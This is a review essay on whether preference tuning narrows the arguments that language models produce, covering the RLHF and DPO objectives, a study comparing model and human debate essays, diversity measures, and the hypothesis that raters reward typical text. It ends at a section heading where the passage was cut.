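# Does preference tuning narrow the range of arguments that language models produce?

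## Preference tuning and what a range of arguments means

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards answers that people, or other models used in their place, prefer. The leading chat assistants have all gone through some form of it. Researchers have found that assistants often give much the same answer when asked an open question many times, and that assistants from different companies tend to make the same few arguments on contested questions. They disagree about how much preference tuning causes this and whether readers lose anything valuable.

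Until 2018, *The New York Times* ran a forum called Room for Debate, where invited writers answered a single question in short essays. One question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) put the same question to models from five companies and compared their essays with those of the nine human writers. From each model they took one representative main argument, meaning the overall claim that an essay defends. All five were in substance the same: Americans should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility that marketing and social anxiety encourage.

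Two of the nine writers argued something close to that. Another wanted better teaching and enforcement of hand washing, because it saves lives. One traced the obsession to social changes in the nineteenth century and to the advertisers who have exploited it since. One argued that societies misunderstand each other because their standards of hygiene differ. One essay was about the futility of rigid control in suburban life, and another was about ritual purification as a search for the sacred. None of the five models had any of these as its representative argument.

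The models' answer is a sensible one, and a reader who wanted only one answer might well choose it. But someone who read all five model essays could easily miss that the question has a history, or that it touches on religion. (The comparison is a demanding one, since an editor filling a debate page has every reason to invite people who disagree.)

### From base model to tuned model

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of the whole answer y, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each reply is one draw from this distribution, so a single reply reveals little about the range of answers the model can produce. Users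 can change how tokens are drawn through settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities.

The probability that a model produces a given argument is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Thousands of phrasings of one argument can each be very unlikely, yet together account for almost everything the model writes on a question.

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on later training, says that a base model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B,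 which has had later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Post-training covers everything developers do after training the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Preference tuning comes next, and uses whole answers to show the model which to give and which to avoid. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. No program can check whether an essay on cleanliness is right, so training for tasks like that relies mostly on preference judgments.

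### How judgments become a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that

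P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

How often raters choose one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Developers then train a reward model to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number.

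This step simplifies the raters' preferences, because the reward model gives the essay on ritual washing one score even if some raters love it and others cannot stand it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference methods fit the average preference in this way and treat the differences between people as noise.

### The objective and its solution

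With a reward in hand, developers could simply train the model to score as high as possible. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that the tuned model π produces. The reference model, π_ref, is the model from which preference tuning starts, normally the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger weight β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference, even where moving away would increase the reward. Rafailov and colleagues write that one purpose of this KL penalty is to keep the output varied and prevent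 mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few answers when many would be acceptable.

The best possible solution has an exact form. Gathering the terms of the objective into one average turns it into −β · KL(π ‖ π_best) plus a quantity that does not depend on π, where

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, the objective reaches its maximum at π = π_best. The tuned probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows which way it pulls.

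Suppose a reference model makes four arguments about cleanliness with the probabilities below. Suppose also that every phrasing of an argument earns the same reward, which is 1 for the moderation argument and 0 for the other three.

| Argument | Reference model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 40% | 64.4% | 97.3% |
| Better hand washing | 30% | 17.8% | 1.3% |
| Standards vary by culture | 20% | 11.9% | 0.9% |
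| Ritual and the sacred | 10% | 5.9% | 0.4% |

A reward gap of 1 means that 27 raters in 100 preferred the other argument to moderation. At β = 0.25 the tuned model hardly ever makes those other arguments, and someone who asked it the question ten times would have about a three in four chance of getting moderation every time. If the four rewards had been equal, the tuned model would have kept the reference proportions exactly at any β, because the objective does not remove variety among answers that the reward model scores alike. It also does little to restore an argument that the reference model almost never makes, because a probability near zero stays near zero unless the reward is very high.

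Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice in terms of the tuned model's own probabilities, and developers can train on it directly by minimising

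−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route with an explicit reward model, remains in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, follows it for open-ended questions so that the reward acts on answers the model is currently producing, where DPO would learn from a fixed set of pairs. The two methods can behave differently in practice for that reason, even though they share an ideal solution.

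### What can narrow

The formula describes one model, and the simplest kind of narrowing is one model repeating itself. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies per question in *Artificial Hivemind*.

Agreement between different models is separate from repetition within one model. If five models each repeated a single argument, a reader could still get five arguments, provided each model had settled on a different one. When they settle on the same one, there must be a common cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on one another's output, but say that the causes remain unclear because companies do not publish the details. Kim and colleagues use the term "argument collapse" for different models' tendency to return to the same small set of plausible arguments.

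Models can also cover less of the range of arguments than people do. Testing for this requires human answers to the same question. Neither of the other measurements can replace them, because a group of models might produce dozens of distinct arguments and still leave out the ones people make.

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as a different answer. In a debate on internet-connected devices, one essay called for "security by design, transparency, and consumer privacy protections" and another for security-by-design standards and transparent data controls that would earn users' trust. Kim and colleagues count these as the same argument in different words. Variety of wording can rise while variety of ideas falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training and asked them for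 stories. From the base model to the final reasoning model, a score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Variety can also appear within a single reply or across repeated replies. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, which it can do in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a public finds acceptable. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This standard is strict, and they concede that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, use the second term more loosely, for variety across repeated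 replies, and this looser sense is the workable one for arguments.

On the cleanliness question, a distributionally pluralistic model would argue for hand washing on one occasion and write about ritual on another, while an Overton-pluralistic model would describe both every time. Preference tuning might reduce distributional pluralism while increasing Overton pluralism, and a test that only compares replies with each other would detect only the reduction. The models' answer about moderation hedges but isn't Overton-pluralistic, because it concedes a point to each side and then defends one position without setting out the others.

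### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which quantity in the formula causes the harm, and some is about whether there is any harm. Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after tuning and concluded that the missing material was mostly unhelpful, and that the useful part had moved into longer single answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question the measurements, arguing that much of the reported sameness arises because replies to one prompt naturally resemble each other. Karouzos and colleagues report that on tasks with checkable answers, the removal of errors explains most of the loss of variety in some cases and little of it in others. Researchers can't work out this share for contested questions, because nobody can first sort the arguments into correct and incorrect.

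Researchers who do see a real loss of variety attribute it to different causes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute it to the reward, because raters tend to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. Other researchers, whose work they review, blame the optimisation, which can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model, as in the β = 0.25 column above. Karouzos and colleagues point to the reference model, because in one line of Olmo 3 models most of the variety had gone by the end of SFT, before any preference tuning. These explanations are compatible because the formula multiplies the reference probability by the reward term, so a narrow starting point and a reward that favours familiar text compound each other's effects.

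The most practical dispute is whether users can get the variety back without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for several answers, with a probability for each, recovers much of it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off a model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers. Schaeffer and colleagues find that prompting reliably raises measured variety. But more variety does not necessarily bring back the missing arguments. When Kim and colleagues told the five models to make their essays on cleanliness as different as possible, four brought up hand washing and four the nineteenth-century origins. Only one brought up ritual purification, and one argued that sterile habits keep Americans from real human connection, which none of the nine writers had said.

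## How models' arguments compare with those of human writers

The cleanliness debate is one of 195 *New York Times* debates in the study that Kim and colleagues published in June 2026. They added 61 forums from *Boston Review*, which commissions replies to a long lead essay. They took 1,039 short human essays (median length 352 words) and 448 longer ones (median 1,150 words) from the two sources. They then collected 23,381 essays from five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7.

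About a third of the model essays came from a prompt that gave only the debate question and let the model choose its position. These essays are the best guide to what a user gets by default, because the other prompts asked for varied essays or assigned the model a human writer's position.

### Extracting and matching the arguments

For each Times debate, each model wrote as many question-only essays as there were human writers, one at a time. Besides the question, the prompt set a length of about 350 words, asked for evidence and reasoning, and told the model to imagine writing on the day the debate appeared, without hindsight. Most of the human essays are years older than the models, so Kim and colleagues left out debates whose natural answer would change within about a year.

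Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced every essay to a one-sentence main argument and a list of sub-arguments, which are the reasons and evidence supporting it. One of the researchers checked these summaries for 30 human essays and found that all 30 main arguments were correct, all 134 sub-arguments were in the text, and nothing substantive was missing.

Gemini 3 Flash then compared arguments from the same debate two at a time and gave each pair one of four labels.

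| Label | Meaning | Example pair of main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same position in different words | Both call for security by design and transparency in internet-connected devices |
| Strong overlap | Same core proposal with different additions | Both want demand to shift to seafood species that can better bear fishing, and one adds regulation |
| Weak overlap | Same leaning but a different central claim | A vegan diet suits most people who plan it well; a strict vegan diet does not suit everyone's biology |
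| Different | No shared position | Cap-and-trade is ineffective and unfair; cap-and-trade is the only feasible way to cut emissions |

The first two labels count as a match. To test the judge, Gemini, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. They agreed with each other on whether a pair matched 90% of the time, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93% of the time. Agreement was lower on the choice among all four labels. The researchers agreed on 72% of pairs, and Gemini agreed with them on 69% and 63%. On the more important question of whether two arguments match, Gemini's judgments are therefore close to those of people, or at least of people who worked on the study.

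### The unique rate

The main measure is the unique rate, the expected share of arguments in a sample of fixed size that no other argument in the sample matches. For a group G and a sample of m arguments, it is

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) · Σᵢ [ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ].

Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The denominator is the number of ways to fill the other m − 1 places in a sample that contains argument i. The numerator is the number of ways to fill them with arguments that don't match argument i.

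An argument's chance of being unique in a sample of five from a group of nine depends on how many of the other eight arguments match it. The other four places in the sample can be filled in 70 ways. If the argument has one match, 35 of those ways leave the match out, so its chance of being unique is 35/70, or 0.5. With two matches the chance is 15/70, about 0.21, and with none it is 1. If two of the nine writers on cleanliness matched each other and the other seven matched nobody, the human unique rate for that debate would be (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/9, or 89%. The five models' representative arguments all matched, so their rate was zero.

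An argument in a larger group has more chances to match another, so Kim and colleagues compared samples of the same size from each group. They used samples of five, or fewer where a debate had fewer than five human writers.

The unique rate measures how often a model makes an argument that no other model makes, not how many distinct arguments there are. If three models made one argument and two made another, the rate would be zero, just as it would if all five made the same argument.

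### Results when models see only the question

| Unique rate | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, 195 Times debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, 61 *Boston Review* forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six newest *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Sub-arguments, 16 Times debates | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, 16 *Boston Review* forums | 42.2% | 16.3% |

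In the Times debates, only about one in 29 model arguments was unique. Human writers had a higher rate of unique arguments there and in 58 of the 61 *Boston Review* forums, so the short format of the Times essays doesn't explain the gap.

About 77% of the arguments that the models shared matched at least one human argument in the same debate, as the moderate answer on cleanliness did. In another Times debate, about what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models' representative arguments balanced the same gain, more competent government services, against the same loss, weaker democratic accountability. One human writer argued that the industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it with blind spots, and another that its lobbying for H-1B work visas displaces American workers. A third thought that technology companies' influence was much like that of any other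 innovative industry.

The models' essays were also less emphatic. In the 97 Times debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. The models supported the proposition more often than people did (56.1% versus 49.7%) and opposed it less often (34.5% versus 43.1%). One researcher labelled 20 essays to check these judgments and agreed with the judge on 14. This check provides little evidence that the judge reliably separated strong from weak support, so the difference in emphasis is less certain than the difference in unique rates.

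All five models may have given the same answer because old debates were in their training data. Kim and colleagues tested this on the six newest *Boston Review* forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, and again found people far more varied than models. The test is limited because, although all six forums are later than Gemini's training cutoff, only one is clearly later than GPT's and only one later than Claude's, and the makers of DeepSeek and Minimax don't disclose their cutoffs. The models' unique rate on the six forums was also nearly twice their rate on all 61. With so few forums, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that familiarity with older debates accounts for some of the models' agreement.

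### Supporting reasons and structure

Two essays with the same main argument can still give a reader very different things to think about. *There's Such a Thing as 'Too Clean'* (Gupta, 2013), published in the Times in May 2013, was probably one of the nine essays on cleanliness. It begins with the pioneers of microbiology, then discusses antibacterial soaps and children whose parents keep them out of public sandboxes. A one-sentence summary would omit most of these details and would probably match the models' answer.

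Kim and colleagues picked 16 Times debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument, so that they could compare reasons separately from positions. The human and model essays contained about the same number of sub-arguments, between four and five each, but 41.0% of the human sub-arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. They could not find enough such debates in *Boston Review*, so there they compared the largest group of agreeing people with the largest group of agreeing models, even where the two groups held different positions.

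These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent pairs count, the rates in the Times debates rise to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. The gap stays about the same size, but most of the models' sub-arguments are now unique. The models were repeating the core of a reason more often than the whole of it, with details that varied from essay to essay. (The researchers' hand-labelled pairs were all main arguments, so they say little about how well the judge handles sub-arguments.)

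Humans and models also gave different kinds of reasons. Gemini 3 Flash compared sets of human and model sub-arguments without being told which were which. Human reasons tended to concern a particular case or measure. One writer cited the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, and another wanted companies to adopt complex passwords and patch software frequently. Minimax wrote that cybersecurity failures "create significant externalities" for the public. Claude, writing about sex offenders, stated that "research indicates" lower reoffending but named no research.

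Some of the published examples do not fit this contrast between abstract and concrete well. GPT's proposal to make crime laboratories independent of police and prosecutors is listed as abstract, but it is about as specific as a call for separate bicycle lanes, which is listed as concrete. The contrast is therefore better treated as a description than as a measurement.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) sorted arguments by type in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* and found that people relied more on personal experience than models did, and less on statistics and logic. Essays that people wrote with heavy help from a model also cited expert opinion more often than essays written without one. A model's essay can therefore look better supported than a person's while containing fewer details that a reader could check.

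The models also ordered their material more regularly than people did. Kim and colleagues had the judge label the role of each paragraph. In the Times debates, a proposal directly followed a paragraph of support 29.4% of the time in the models' essays and 12.3% of the time in human ones. People more often followed support with more support. The same two differences appeared in *Boston Review*, but there the models also stayed longer on rebuttals than people did, unlike in the Times debates. These labels are the least reliable in the study. The judge's set of roles for a paragraph exactly matched the researchers' final answer only 51% of the time, and two researchers working separately agreed with each other only 54% of the time.

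### One typical answer for each model

Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the unique rates for models count only one per debate, the most central essay in the model's largest group of equivalent answers. All the human essays count, including unusual ones. The 3.4% figure therefore compares five models' typical answers with essays by individual people, and some of the gap would appear even if each model varied as much as people do.

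A hypothetical case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 40% of people make the same argument, and everyone else makes an argument that no other person makes. In a sample of five people, the expected unique rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 65%, almost exactly the human rate in the Times debates. Now suppose each of five models has this same spread of arguments. If researchers drew hundreds of essays from each model and kept its most frequent argument, they would get the common argument all five times, and the unique rate would be zero.

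The real study drew about five essays per model for the average Times debate. With so few, the common argument would sometimes appear only once or not at all. If researchers then picked one of the five essays at random, the models' unique rate would be about 29%. The choice of representatives could therefore account for more than half of the gap in this example. The observed 3.4% is still far below 29%, which suggests that the models were more concentrated than people, though real debates will not follow this simple pattern. Comparing individual model essays with individual human essays would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues report no such unique rate for question-only prompts.

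Looking at a single answer from each model can also hide differences between models. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, repeatedly asked nine models for ranked lists of answers to 100 open-ended prompts and grouped the items into concepts. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 prompts, but agreement was slight on the 13 broadest. It was 0.03 on those prompts and 0.24 on the 24 narrowest, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. Some of this contrast is circular, because the measure of breadth partly depends on how much the models agree. In a version of the test that gave the models personas, a simple classifier correctly identified 88% of the time which of the nine had produced a set of concepts, using the concepts alone.

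This makes it less likely that the five essay-writing models can produce only one argument each. But a request for a list asks for alternatives, while someone who asks for an essay gets whichever argument the model puts first, so the typical answer matters more to them than those further down the list.

### Who the human writers were

The human baseline is unusual. Wellesley College's *Political Science Professor Urges Reversal of Traditional Debate Format* describes the Times forum as one that invites knowledgeable outside contributors. The editors may have wanted writers with different specialities as well as different opinions. Nine randomly chosen people might have produced fewer distinct arguments about cleanliness, and perhaps none about ritual purification.

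The contributors also wrote as themselves, while all the models received the same instructions, including one to draw on what a "thoughtful, well-informed person" would have known at the time. This shared role could make the models' essays more alike.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. ArtsJournal's *Why Are Americans Obsessed With Germs?* quotes the Times introduction to the cleanliness debate, which contained two questions. The first was "What makes us so eager to be clean?" and the second was whether this eagerness was noble and healthy, or whether Americans should "relax a little". The essay on the nineteenth century addresses the first question, while the models' shared argument mainly addresses the second, to which moderation is an obvious answer. The models' argument includes marketing and social anxiety only in passing.

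Studies with other human baselines suggest that the editors' choices are not the whole explanation. Majer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, used book reviews, which are not commissioned to present opposing views. The standard deviation of the human ratings was 1.30, while for the five models in their basic setup it ranged from 0.35 to 0.86. The models' ratings therefore varied less than people's, though a rating reveals little about the reasons behind it. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, found that in idea-generation tasks and fan fiction, models covered less of the range of human responses than an equal-sized human sample did, though they measured coverage by the similarity of embeddings, or numerical representations of text.

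*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) comes closer to studying argument, since it concerns the reasons that people and models give for their judgments on moral dilemmas. It reports that, from a list of 60 values, nine of the ten most common were the same for people and models. But the models drew on a narrower set of values, and the difference was larger on dilemmas where people were divided. This resembles the Times result, in which the models made familiar human arguments and the less common ones were missing.

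Online discussions offer a larger pool of human views. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and tested how many a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief of their own. This baseline also has a selection problem. A peer reviewer pointed out that the researchers had kept threads with many contradictory views, and that Reddit's users are not typical of the population.

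### Counting factual claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted factual claims instead of arguments, on a much larger scale. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims. Software then grouped two claims together if each implied the other, so a claim and its denial went into separate groups even if they shared most of their words.

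Their measure of variety comes from ecology, where it serves to compare the numbers of species in different places. If pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i, the Hill-Shannon diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

D equals K when K groups are equally common and is lower when a few groups dominate, so it can be read as an effective number of different claims. In the earlier example of four arguments about cleanliness, diversity is 3.6 for the reference model and 1.2 for the model tuned with β = 0.25. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so Wright and colleagues reduced the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of what its model would produce.

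Wright and colleagues found that the diversity of models' claims rose between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Every model was still less diverse than ordinary web search. Up to 40 Google results per topic had an average diversity of 3,110, while GPT-5, the most diverse model, reached 2,621. Giving models web pages raised their diversity by about 657, from an average of 940. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, which the researchers tentatively attribute to larger models' greater capacity to memorise. The researchers also matched claims about eight countries to Wikipedia, and for five of them the models reflected the English pages more than the local-language ones.

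The rising trend does not contradict the result on arguments, because a newer model might mention many more facts about democracy and still reach the same conclusion every time. The 200 requests also brought out variety that one question would not, and the comparison with search covers what many people would see in total if they asked in different ways. The trend also depends on the measure, since most of the improvement over time disappeared when Wright and colleagues scored the same replies by the average similarity of their embeddings.

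Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied questions with many valid answers, explanations or lines of reasoning. In the two domains they tested, leading models often gave the same few standard ones. Because the ones the models neglected were also valid, avoiding mistakes cannot fully explain why the range was so narrow.

### The missing base models

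Neither Kim and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues tested a base model. The five models in the debate study are fully trained assistants, and their agreement could have begun at any stage of training. Kim and colleagues suggest that alignment training may favour safe, broadly acceptable reasons, and they found that automatic evaluators tend to prefer common arguments. Preference tuning is therefore a plausible cause, but they did not measure how varied the same models' arguments were before it. The cause of the rise in factual diversity is also hard to identify, because successive models differ in their training data and design as well as in their post-training.

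## The view that raters reward typical text

Zhang and colleagues attribute the sameness of models' answers to what they call typicality bias. They argue that raters favour text that feels familiar, so preference data lean towards the conventional before any training begins. Their paper came out in October 2025, and they presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Unlike explanations that blame the optimisation, theirs implies that even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation could narrow a model's output, because both would reproduce the bias in the data.

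The idea has spread quickly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026), a study of repeated names in model-written stories, credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying a root cause of mode collapse.

### The psychology and the reward

The hypothesis rests on four ideas from psychology. Through the mere-exposure effect, people come to like what they encounter often. The availability heuristic makes easily recalled content seem more likely. Research on processing fluency suggests that people judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Schema congruity theory predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. A rater with these habits, choosing between two equally good essays on cleanliness, would lean towards the one about moderation.

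To turn familiarity into a number, Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability of a text under a base model. Trained on an enormous body of writing, such a model gives conventional text a higher probability. (This is a stand-in, since a phrase can be common on the web and new to a particular rater.) They then write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight of the typicality bias. The last term, ε(x), is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is zero, raters judge quality alone. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers earns the higher reward, and if α is negative, the less typical one does.

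### From the reward to a sharper distribution

The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β), as the solution to the training objective showed. Zhang and colleagues take the base model as the reference model and put their reward into this formula:

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp(α log π_ref(y | x)/β).

The noise term has gone because it multiplies every answer to a prompt by the same amount. Since exp(c log p) is the same as p^c, the final factor is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the first factor gives

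π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers of equal quality, the factor containing r_true is the same, so their probabilities after tuning are proportional to their base probabilities raised to the power γ. If one answer was k times as probable as another before tuning, it is k^γ times as probable afterwards.

Suppose three arguments are equally good and, for the moment, that each has only one possible wording.

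| | Base model | γ = 2 (α = β) | γ = 5 (α = 4β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First argument | 50% | 65.8% | 91.9% |
| Second argument | 30% | 23.7% | 7.1% |
| Third argument | 20% | 10.5% | 0.9% |

The first argument's share increases even though it is no better than the others. Without the bias, the proportions would not have changed. The increase depends on α/β, so a slight bias can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. For example, an α of 0.1 produces the right-hand column if β is 0.025.

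A better answer can overcome the bias. With α at 0.5, the third argument would need a quality advantage of 0.46 over the first to keep its original odds relative to it. An answer with that advantage would win about 61% of comparisons decided on quality alone.

The formula could also explain why models from different companies give similar answers, which a quirk of one company's raters would not. If base models trained on much the same text assign the highest probability to the same answers, sharpening would push all of them towards those answers.

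The reference model is normally the SFT model. In that case, the tuned model's distribution over equally good answers is proportional to the SFT model's distribution multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The bias still favours answers that are probable under the base model, but it acts on the range of answers that remains after fine-tuning.

### The HelpSteer test

The main evidence that α is positive comes from a dataset that Nvidia researchers describe in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States scored some 37,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They scored each answer on its own instead of choosing between two.

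Zhang and colleagues treated helpfulness as the reward and correctness as true quality. In 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score, they tested whether the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness score. They used the difference in average log-probability per token as the predictor. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both with a standard error of about 0.07.

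Raters chose an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival about 59% of the time. This preference was moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers used 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness instead of matching on it, the estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

These figures probably overstate the bias across the whole dataset. HelpSteer has up to four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, which gives well over 40,000 possible pairs. Many of these must have been excluded because both answers had the same helpfulness score, and a regression on which answer won cannot use ties. Typicality made no visible difference in the tied pairs, so its average effect is weaker than the coefficients suggest.

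The appendix extends the test to four other preference datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These checks are much weaker because they don't adjust for quality, and good answers may be more probable than bad ones. The rate was also generally higher with larger base models, which would happen if a stronger model's probabilities tracked quality more closely. Only two of the four datasets, HelpSteer2 and one of summaries, rely entirely on human judgments. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in a third, and the fourth mixes sources.

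### Whether equal correctness means equal quality

Two answers can contain the same facts while one is much easier to follow. In HelpSteer, correctness means including all the pertinent facts without errors, and coherence means consistency and clarity of expression. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63, but Zhang and colleagues did not match answers on coherence.

This matters because clear text is often more probable. Wang and colleagues used a base model's perplexity, which falls as average probability per token rises, to gauge how coherent a model's answers were. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect a preference for clear writing rather than a bias toward typical text. HelpSteer includes a coherence score for every answer, so adding it to the regression would be an easy check.

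The correctness scores are also coarse and noisy. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that only one annotator scored each answer in the original dataset. Early in the collection of scores for its successor, agreement between annotators on correctness was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Clearer guidance and quality checks raised this to 0.72. Two answers that one annotator scored the same may therefore differ in correctness, and the more typical answer may be the more correct one.

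HelpSteer2 would allow a better test. Zhang and colleagues say that most of their additional datasets lack separate labels for correctness and helpfulness, but HelpSteer2 has both, from at least three annotators per answer. The two labels correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.85 in HelpSteer. When annotators agree more closely, correctness seems to account for nearly all of their helpfulness scores, which leaves less room for typicality to affect them.

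HelpSteer's material also limits the evidence. Its answers average only 497 characters, and many of its prompts ask the model to extract facts from a document, summarize or rewrite. A rater who prefers conventional wording in a summary of a business document may not object to an unusual argument about religion and washing.

### Average likelihood and whole texts

The formula for γ uses the log-probability of an entire text, which is the sum over its tokens. The HelpSteer estimates use the average. The two differ by a factor of n, the number of tokens, so an α fitted to the average cannot go straight into the formula. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for texts of n tokens is

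γ = 1 + α/(nβ).

The correction lowers γ from 6.7 to 1.06 when β = 0.1 and the answer is 100 tokens long, roughly the HelpSteer average. The uncorrected value, which comes from putting 0.57 directly into the original formula, would mean near-total collapse in the three-argument example. For an essay of 350 words, or about 450 tokens, the corrected value is 1.01.

An exponent close to 1 can still matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ by enormous factors. If two 100-token answers differ in average log-probability by one standard deviation of the gaps in the matched pairs, their rewards differ by about 0.35. At β = 0.1, tuning would then multiply the odds of the more typical answer by about 33. So the HelpSteer result is compatible with a strong effect on wording, but it does not justify applying a high γ to a table of three arguments.

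Raters also reward probability only up to a point. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), a different group, asked crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences from GPT-2 for *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. Ratings rose with log-probability and then fell. The most probable continuations tended to repeat themselves, and one about the Atlanta Falcons football team began the prompt again. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) likewise found that high-quality text usually has a log-probability near the model's average, not near its maximum. A linear term such as α log π_ref can therefore describe raters over only part of the log-probability range. Zhang and colleagues' argument survives this objection because it can be limited to meaningful answers of similar quality.

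### From likely texts to likely arguments

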